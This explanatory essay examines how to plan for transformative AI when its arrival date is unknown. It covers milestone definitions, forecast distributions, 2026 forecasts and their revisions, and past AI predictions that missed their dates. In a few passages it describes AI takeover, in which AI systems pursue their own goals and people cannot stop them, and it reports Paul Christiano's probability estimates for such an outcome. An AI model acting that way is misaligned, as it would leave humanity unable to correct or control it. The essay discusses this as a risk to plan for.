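# Sprint or Marathon: Planning for Transformative AI When Its Arrival Date Is Unknown

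## What do "sprint" and "marathon" mean for AI timelines?

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the world's rate of technological progress, or by being able to take over from humanity if its aims went wrong. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and credible forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. People whose plans depend on the date, such as safety researchers, charitable funders and defence officials, often ask whether they are in a sprint or a marathon. A sprint plan uses up reserves of energy, money or goodwill to have an effect within a few years, while a marathon plan preserves and builds up those reserves so that they last for decades. People who misjudge the date may exhaust their reserves before transformative AI arrives, or still have most of them unused when it does.

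### The milestone

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and the choice of milestone can move the date by decades. The most familiar milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, but people disagree about the exact definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scored 27% and its GPT-5 of 2025 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills.

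*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under the family based on task performance but not under three others, and the economic family was inconclusive without data on machines replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight. The choice of definition can also move a forecast by decades, even between milestones that would sound much the same to most readers. The paper cites survey results in which AI researchers gave even odds by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but even odds only by 2116 for the full automation of labour.

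In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues against giving up on such vague terms. He imagines hikers planning to climb a mountain that rises into the clouds. They pack ropes for the low visibility inside the cloud and cameras for the view above it. Hours into the climb they notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens and later thins again. None of them could name the step at which they entered the cloud, but they were inside it at some point and above it later, and the two ideas helped them plan. For Ord, AGI is the cloud, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is the clear air above. The concepts help most from a distance and least in the haze, where he thinks AI may already be. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the frontier systems of the time should count as AGI. Ord finds that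 claim debatable and would not yet make it himself.

Ambiguity about when a milestone has been reached matters more for a narrow forecast than for a wide one. If people might argue for two years over whether a milestone has passed, that hardly affects a forecast spread over thirty years, but it makes the difference between next spring and next autumn too small to be meaningful.

Ord prefers transformative AI to AGI as the milestone for planning, because most plans need to have their effect before it arrives, and those that take longer are likely to be heavily disrupted. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin and Ord, 2026), he describes its arrival as the deadline for having an impact.

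### A forecast as a spread of years

A careful forecaster divides 100% of the probability among the years in which the milestone might arrive and "much later or never", rather than naming one year. The numbers in this table are invented, but their shape, an early peak with a long right tail, is typical of published forecasts.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Hazard rate (per year) |
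|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% | 6.0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 16% | 10.6% |
| 2029 | 12% | 28% | 14.3% |
| 2030 | 9% | 37% | 12.5% |
| 2031 | 7% | 44% | 11.1% |
| 2032 | 6% | 50% | 10.7% |
| 2033–2042 | 25% | 75% | about 6.7% |
| 2043–2062 | 15% | 90% | about 4.5% |
| After 2062, or never | 10% | – | – |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2029. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, here the end of 2032. The 80% interval leaves a tenth of the probability on each side, so it runs from 2028, when the running total passes 10%, to 2062, when it reaches 90%. The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone arrives in the coming year given that it has not arrived yet. At the start of 2029, 84 of the original 100 points remain, and 12 of them belong to 2029, so the hazard rate for that year is 12/84, or 14.3%.

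These four numbers can leave very different impressions of the same forecast. Someone who hears "most likely in 2029" may miss that the forecaster gives only a 28% chance of arrival by the end of that year. Real forecasts can be misread in the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast curve for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reads from it a peak in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. If Kokotajlo had told a minister "four years", Ord suggests, the minister would have heard something like "between three and five".

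The tail also matters for anyone choosing a pace, because the median wait can grow as years pass without the milestone. Suppose that 2027, 2028 and 2029 all pass without it, and the forecaster learns nothing else. Seventy-two percentage points of probability remain, and the new median falls in the second half of the 2030s. The median wait was six years at the start, and after three years it is longer than that.

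### What the metaphor assumes

Runners can choose a sensible pace because they know the distance in advance, their limited energy runs out sooner the faster they go, and nothing depends on their effort after the finish line. In a race, they also have rivals, and whoever finishes first wins.

Unlike runners, people planning for transformative AI don't know how long the race is, and its length depends partly on human choices. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and wrote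 that the world lacks those tools today. So people might be able to delay transformative AI, but nobody currently has a reliable way to do it.

The race to transformative AI has no sharp finish line, as the hikers' cloud illustrates. Work might not end there either. If transformative AI arrived without catastrophe, governments and researchers would presumably still have a great deal to do. Writers on rivalry between states make a related complaint. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* contrasts AI with the Space Race, where everyone understood that the aim was to land people on the Moon. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the contest between the United States and China as an ongoing competition with no clear end state.

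Like runners, people preparing for transformative AI have limited reserves, since they tire and can spend a grant only once. But their reserves can also grow, unlike a runner's in the middle of a race, because invested money earns a return and trained researchers train others. Only some versions of the problem involve a rival. The metaphor holds up best as a description of a trade-off in which working harder now leaves less capacity for later, and nobody knows how much time is left.

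People apply the metaphor to three different things, which causes some of the confusion. The first is a person's working pace. Some people drop their hobbies and other long-standing interests to work on AI safety, and in arguments about burnout, critics answer that a wait of five to thirty years calls for the habits of a marathon runner. The second is the resources of a whole field. When Ord writes that "we don't know if that race is a sprint or a marathon", he is discussing how much of the community's work should go to projects that need five or more years to pay off. The third is national strategy. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorts American opinion into the three camps of the title, and notes that a country that sprinted for AGI might have to scrap a new fighter aircraft or submarine.

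An answer for one of these does not determine the answer for the others. A foundation could spend its whole endowment in four years while its staff work normal hours. A government could plan for decades of competition and still want a particular team to work through the weekend.

### Arrival, takeoff and effort

"How long have we got?" also combines three questions that need separate answers: when AI will reach the milestone, how fast it will improve afterwards, and how hard anyone should work now. The speed of improvement after a stated level is called takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a group that measures AI abilities, defines the timeline as the time until the Superhuman AI Researcher exists and the takeoff as the time from then to superintelligence.

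In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that people who appear to agree about dates now disagree about takeoff. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI improves itself to vastly superhuman levels within months while the physical world hardly changes, then delivers centuries of technology in months or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs robots and factories as well as software, so it builds up more gradually, but it still makes the world unrecognisable within years. Many people who doubt the risks expect no takeoff, only research that goes modestly faster or avoids stagnating.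 People with any of these three views could give 2028 as their date.

AI's arrival date and the speed of takeoff are probably linked, but people disagree about the direction. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon. One common reason is that an early arrival leaves less time to build up unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump. Critics reply that computing can still expand a lot, so the jump could be large even now. Cotra expects the opposite link, in which someone who believes in a slower takeoff probably also expects a later date for the first milestone.

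No forecast alone settles how hard to work, and even a near arrival date doesn't necessarily call for a sprint. Suppose two researchers are both confident that transformative AI will arrive in 2028. If one expects a fast takeoff, nearly everything useful has to be finished before then, and the case for a sprint is strong. If the other expects a slow takeoff, some of the most valuable work may come in the few years after 2028, when the systems are there to study, and a researcher who arrives exhausted would be poorly placed to do it.

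### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

The most common labels for timelines are "short" and "long", and the meanings of both have changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might come within a lifetime, perhaps within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start at once because it could take just as long. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years or so, and concluded that worrying about it was premature. To show how bold the short view once was, Toner cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a probability of more than 10% that such AI would arrive by 2036.

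By 2026, according to Ord, people with short timelines, such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected genius-level AI within about five years, while many staunch defenders of long timelines were talking about 10 or 20 years, which had once counted as short. This shift may be mostly confined to people who follow AI closely. A reader who replied to Toner on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled a room of computational physicists who, when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them, laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". This is a single anecdote, and better evidence of what physicists expected than of what AI will do, but it is a reason not to take "everyone's timelines" literally. Among those who do follow AI, timelines are still changing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected another round of revisions in November and included a section on the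 many who remain sceptical.

Defining the terms with numbers avoids some of this drift. Early arrival means transformative AI within about five years, and late arrival means more than about fifteen years away. Counting from the end of 2026, the invented forecast in the table puts the probability of early arrival at 44% and of late arrival at a little over a quarter. The remaining probability, nearly 30%, falls in the decade between, which is too far off for a sprint and rather soon for a plan that takes decades to produce results.

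## When do forecasters now expect transformative AI?

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters expected the decisive milestones within a year or two. That spring, a large panel of experts answering a somewhat different question had expected its milestones around 2050. The differences in question and timing explain some of the gap, but much of it is disagreement.

### The main forecasts of 2026

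The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts some of the earliest dates. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" arriving before 2028, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

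The group arrived at 2027 using several methods. If AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, keeps improving linearly at its recent rate, it reaches the required level in July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertain inputs. Extrapolating from the speed-ups that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. The group also ran its larger simulation, which includes the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and kept only the runs that matched the acceleration METR had just estimated. The median of those runs was February 2027, but it was later when the group also required the runs to match a slower pace in May. Several of these methods rely on data from a single company, Anthropic, so their agreement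 is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be. The group published in a hurry because it thought the news was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Paul Christiano gave similar odds that month, without a published model. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. He put the chance of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in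 about a month.

A week earlier, Christiano had given a longer-range forecast in a lecture in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Although this is a forecast of a disaster, it also implies a timeline for capability. AI must be powerful enough to take over before it can do so, so even odds of a takeover within three years imply at least even odds of AI that powerful in the same period.

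The later dates come mostly from panel surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, together with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked them whether and when a commercially available AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

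People can easily drop the words "assuming that happens" when they repeat these dates. If a fifth of the probability lies on "not this century", then the chance by 2039 is 80% of 25%, or 20%, and the chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance passes 50% only in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The same experts were less conservative about AI's effects. On average, they gave a 24% chance that its impact by 2040 would rank with that of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with that of the rise of humans.

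Toby Ord's forecast, his own judgment as of March 2026, falls between the two groups. In his essay for Forethought, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

Many people also cite Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public. Its main question on general AI, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass several tests. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, one test is a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which judges try to expose the machine. The Metaculus median was April 2030 in February 2025 and July 2032 in August 2025, when the middle half of the probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041.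 Both forecasts predate 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the site's users expect now.

### Matching the milestones

Choosing a different milestone can change the forecast date. The extreme case is the 69-year gap between two nearly synonymous milestones in the survey of AI researchers. On Metaculus, the forecast for a "weakly general" system (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*) stood at October 2027 in the autumn of 2025, nearly five years earlier than the August forecast for the harder question. The framing of a question can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

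But definitions don't explain most of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The AI Futures milestone demands more ability, since AI must match the best experts rather than the 90th-percentile professional, yet the group expects it decades sooner than the panel expects its own. The panel's question adds requirements about cost, commercial release and agreement among panelists, which could delay its milestone by some years. They seem unlikely to add twenty unless something stopped companies from selling such a valuable product. The panel also answered six months earlier, before the evidence that led the other forecasters to change their estimates.

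*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because two forecasters discussed the same milestone in person on 27 November. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher known for forecasting later dates, gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%.

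They disagree mainly about whether better software alone can drive such an explosion. Even with a fixed stock of computer chips and no new data except what AI generates itself, better AI might find ways to use those resources more efficiently, and the resulting AI might find further ways, until ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it more than a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks the fully automated AI researcher is slightly more likely than not to arrive in 2027, and expects it to quickly fix many of the weaknesses of present systems.

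This disagreement also affects how much the choice of milestone matters. Kokotajlo expects the milestones to come close together, because each one speeds the arrival of the next, so a careless definition would shift his forecast by perhaps a year. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so in his view many years could separate an AI that is an impressive researcher from an automated economy, and a careless definition could shift his forecast by a decade.

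People who share much of the AI Futures Project's outlook also disagree. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas the group called it "likely". He would still be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Sarma and colleagues write more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

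Two forecasts can differ as much because of their conditions as because of their definitions. Suppose a forecaster gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and also sees a 25% chance of a slowdown large enough to delay it until 2028 or later. The overall chance for 2027 is then 75% of 60%, or 45%. The forecaster can truthfully call arrival in 2027 "likely" in a technical post that assumes no slowdown, and "less likely than not" when telling a minister the overall chance.

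### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has published more of its revisions than most forecasters, so readers can see why its forecasts changed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out in April 2025. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. So the year in the title was never the group's median, though many readers thought it was.

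| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 | Probably during 2027 |

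The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The rows use different milestones, so only the middle three are strictly comparable.

Most forecasters moved their forecasts later during 2025. Of the individual forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, only Benjamin Todd moved earlier that year. The Metaculus median moved later by more than two years between February and August, and the AI Futures Project came to think it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the time of the scenario. But everyone in the *Visualization* who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

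In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave mostly technical reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They relied heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. New models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024, and METR's revised measurements made that trend steeper. The group had assumed that the horizon doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo cut this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. After using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to about one year.

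By August the group was uneasy about relying on time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to the milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, meaning that AI added one engineer's worth of work to each engineer. He guessed that this added work doubled every five months and that the milestone would come at an uplift of 20. The added work would then have to grow from 1 to 19 engineers' worth, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. The group's full model gives an earlier date because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding.

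All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident, but his colleagues stayed much less certain. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder was January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's was January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. The AI Futures Project explained that Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. From that update on, the group stated that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, which had been ambiguous for some of its earlier numbers.

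The November revision was the largest. Its main cause was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's August model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Within three months, Lifland went from expecting an Automated Coder in January 2030 to expecting a more demanding milestone in 2027.

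This record could be a reason to trust the group or to discount it. The group has revised its forecasts in both directions, and it gave specific reasons for the 2026 revisions. But a median that moves by two years in a quarter can't be precise to within a year. The model also gave odds of less than one in 25 to something that was later observed, which is a reason to doubt the model as well as to move its dates earlier.

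### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of trying to settle whether timelines are short or long. His main reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast must believe that the experts who disagree are almost certainly wrong, yet when two equally capable people disagree, each turns out to be closer to the truth only about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one is well placed to judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

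He adds that each expert's own forecast already covers a wide range of dates. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each drew a curve for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had an early peak and a long right tail, and they overlapped considerably. In a set of leading forecasts that the research group Epoch AI collected the same year, every 80% interval spanned at least fifty years. People who seem to disagree about dates may therefore be describing different parts of the same curve. Ord's own distribution, for example, supports both the claim that AI could transform the world within a few years and the claim that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

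Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts by US presidential term to show what is lost when a forecast is reduced to one number. As of March, the forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later than that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. It would be unprepared for an earlier arrival and would ignore the opportunities of a later one.

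Ord suggests that simply mixing the three experts' curves is a reasonable approach. The invented forecasts below show the effect of mixing. The last column gives the early and late forecasters equal weight, so each entry is the average of the two beside it.

| Period | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| 2029–2031 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
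| 2032–2036 | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 2037–2046 | 8% | 26% | 17% |
| 2047–2066 | 3% | 25% | 14% |
| After 2066, or never | 4% | 20% | 12% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the early forecaster's median is late 2028 and the late forecaster's is early 2045. Neither median is a good planning date for the mixture, which has a 30% chance of arrival within two years, by the end of 2028, and a 70% chance of no arrival by then.

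Planning for a date between the two medians doesn't help much either. Their midpoint is the end of 2036, while the median of the mixture is early 2034. 2034 is a strange date to plan around, because transformative AI has only a 12% chance of arriving in the five-year period that contains it. Most of the probability lies well before or well after that period.

### Whether new evidence justifies narrowing

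Ord's argument depends on there being too little evidence to pin the date down. He made that argument in March, and people who have since narrowed their forecasts can reply that the evidence has changed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes moving in three months from "at least the better part of a decade" to superintelligence by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He reasoned from AI's sudden success in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, to AI research, where many results are also checkable. Kokotajlo's forecast has shifted too. In March his curve gave 28% by January 2029, and by late November he was above 50% for a similar milestone.

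This is a fair objection to treating a wide forecast as permanent. It also weakens the argument that equally informed forecasters disagree, because the panelists who answered in April and May had not seen what the November forecasters saw. Their forecasts differ partly because their information did. Deferring to the panel is not obviously safer either. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

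Evidence for an early arrival moves the median much faster than it shrinks the late tail. Suppose something happens that is three times as likely if the early forecaster in the table is right than if the late one is. The early forecaster's weight then rises from a half to three quarters. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 rises from 30% to about 43%, and the median moves from early 2034 to the spring of 2030, but the chance of arrival after 2036 only falls from 43% to 29%. Removing the tail would take evidence against whatever might hold AI back for decades, such as a software feedback loop that stalls, and a few months of fast progress are only weak evidence against that.

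The November updates are also not fully independent, because many of the forecasters were reacting to the same METR report. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the updates, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline and suspects that others are only now responding to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. Erdil and Kokotajlo had both had three weeks to consider the report when they met, and their probabilities still differed, at 20% and more than 50%. This is the kind of lasting disagreement Ord had in mind, although it is much smaller than their medians make it seem.

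Ord's curve predates all of this and may no longer reflect his view. His one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years now looks low, because Erdil, a well-known sceptic of early dates, gives about the same odds to AI surpassing every human expert within little more than two years. Anyone who adopted Ord's curve in March has good reason to move a substantial share of its probability into the next three years, but much less reason to rule out arrival after 2040.

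## Why did many forecasts expect AI too soon?

Confident forecasts of thinking machines are almost as old as computers, and most of the famous ones missed their dates. Sceptics cite that record against anyone who now expects superhuman AI in 2027. But some of the old forecasts were more modest than people now assume, and several came true decades late.

### The first deadlines

People often trace AI's early optimism to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for ten men to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if a well-chosen group worked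 on it for a summer. They were forecasting progress rather than a finished thinking machine, and the forecast is too vague to have clearly failed. Their view of the obstacles looks less accurate in hindsight. They accepted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the main difficulty was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

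In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made bolder forecasts, with deadlines. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. He also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that another would write music critics would take seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the evidence he gave. One program had learned to tell two written characters apart, another could find proofs of theorems, one played checkers fairly well, and several could play chess at a basic level.

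IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so that forecast took forty years to come true instead of ten. In emails with Rapaport, Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). That is too generous given how far off the dates were, but he was right about the direction of progress. The hundreds of recent mathematical results that Christiano pointed to in November 2026 leave little doubt that the forecast about theorems has also come true.

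Other pioneers gave dates for more general machines. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved from 1979 to 1994 in eleven years, though the two milestones differ somewhat.

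### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had once promised. Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little useful result, and even printed characters had proved surprisingly hard for machines to recognise. Yet scientists were still writing to Lighthill with new dates. One letter mentioned an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s, and another mentioned machines that would surpass human intelligence by 2000.

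Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion" more than any other general cause. If a program searching for a proof has ten possible moves at every step, it must check up to 1,000 sequences to find a three-step proof, but up to 100 billion billion to find a twenty-step one. A computer ten times as fast gets only one step further in the same time. A program that solves small puzzles by searching may therefore be far from solving large ones.

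British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the report. But Lighthill's criticism of other people's forecasts was more accurate than his own forecasts. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and doubted that translation programs would ever be versatile enough to have commercial value.

### Whether the famous forecasts were typical

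People repeat the boldest forecasts, so famous quotations may misrepresent what most researchers thought. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read the originals in context and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. He found that some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might need only a couple of decades of work, but that later writers had exaggerated some of the best-known claims.

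Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant human-level AI. Darrach (1970) reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". That quote may have been invented, since Minsky denied saying it and Muehlhauser found many other reasons to distrust the article, in which Alan Turing appears as "Ronald Turing".

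The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. It found that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. Unless the chatbots of 2022 count as human-level, the second group was also wrong and the third, the largest, was right. Disappointment with AI had already set in by 1972, so a survey ten years earlier might have found more optimism.

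Researchers then became more careful. Muehlhauser's sources contained only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. He thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which imitated specialists' decisions in narrow areas. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues about the consequences of overselling.

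Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied past AI predictions statistically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

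According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. In this sample, 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). Fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise had helped. They also rejected the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

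The cluster around twenty years is weaker evidence of error than it looks. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1960 was wrong, but the same forecast made in 2012 gives a date of 2032, which is well within the range that forecasters now take seriously. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from a collection that began with the same institute's work. About 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people who had answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. The disagreement among the experts is stronger evidence against their forecasts. Their dates were commonly fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong whenever AI arrives.

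### Why the dates were wrong

Early researchers often mistook the part of the problem they had solved for the whole. Many believed that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human thought, so a program that played a little chess seemed like a start on everything else. When Deep Blue won, it could do almost nothing except play chess. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* dismissed much of Lighthill's argument but described a similar mistake among McCarthy's own colleagues. Every so often, he wrote, someone invented a general problem-solving scheme, believed that any kind of knowledge would fit into it, and published predictions with dates on that basis. The predictions might have come true if the schemes had been as general as their inventors thought. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy".

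Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed for a different reason. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two other AI researchers on stage objected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10%. Their average salary had reached $571,000, and hospitals could not find enough of them. American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025, according to Inside Story.

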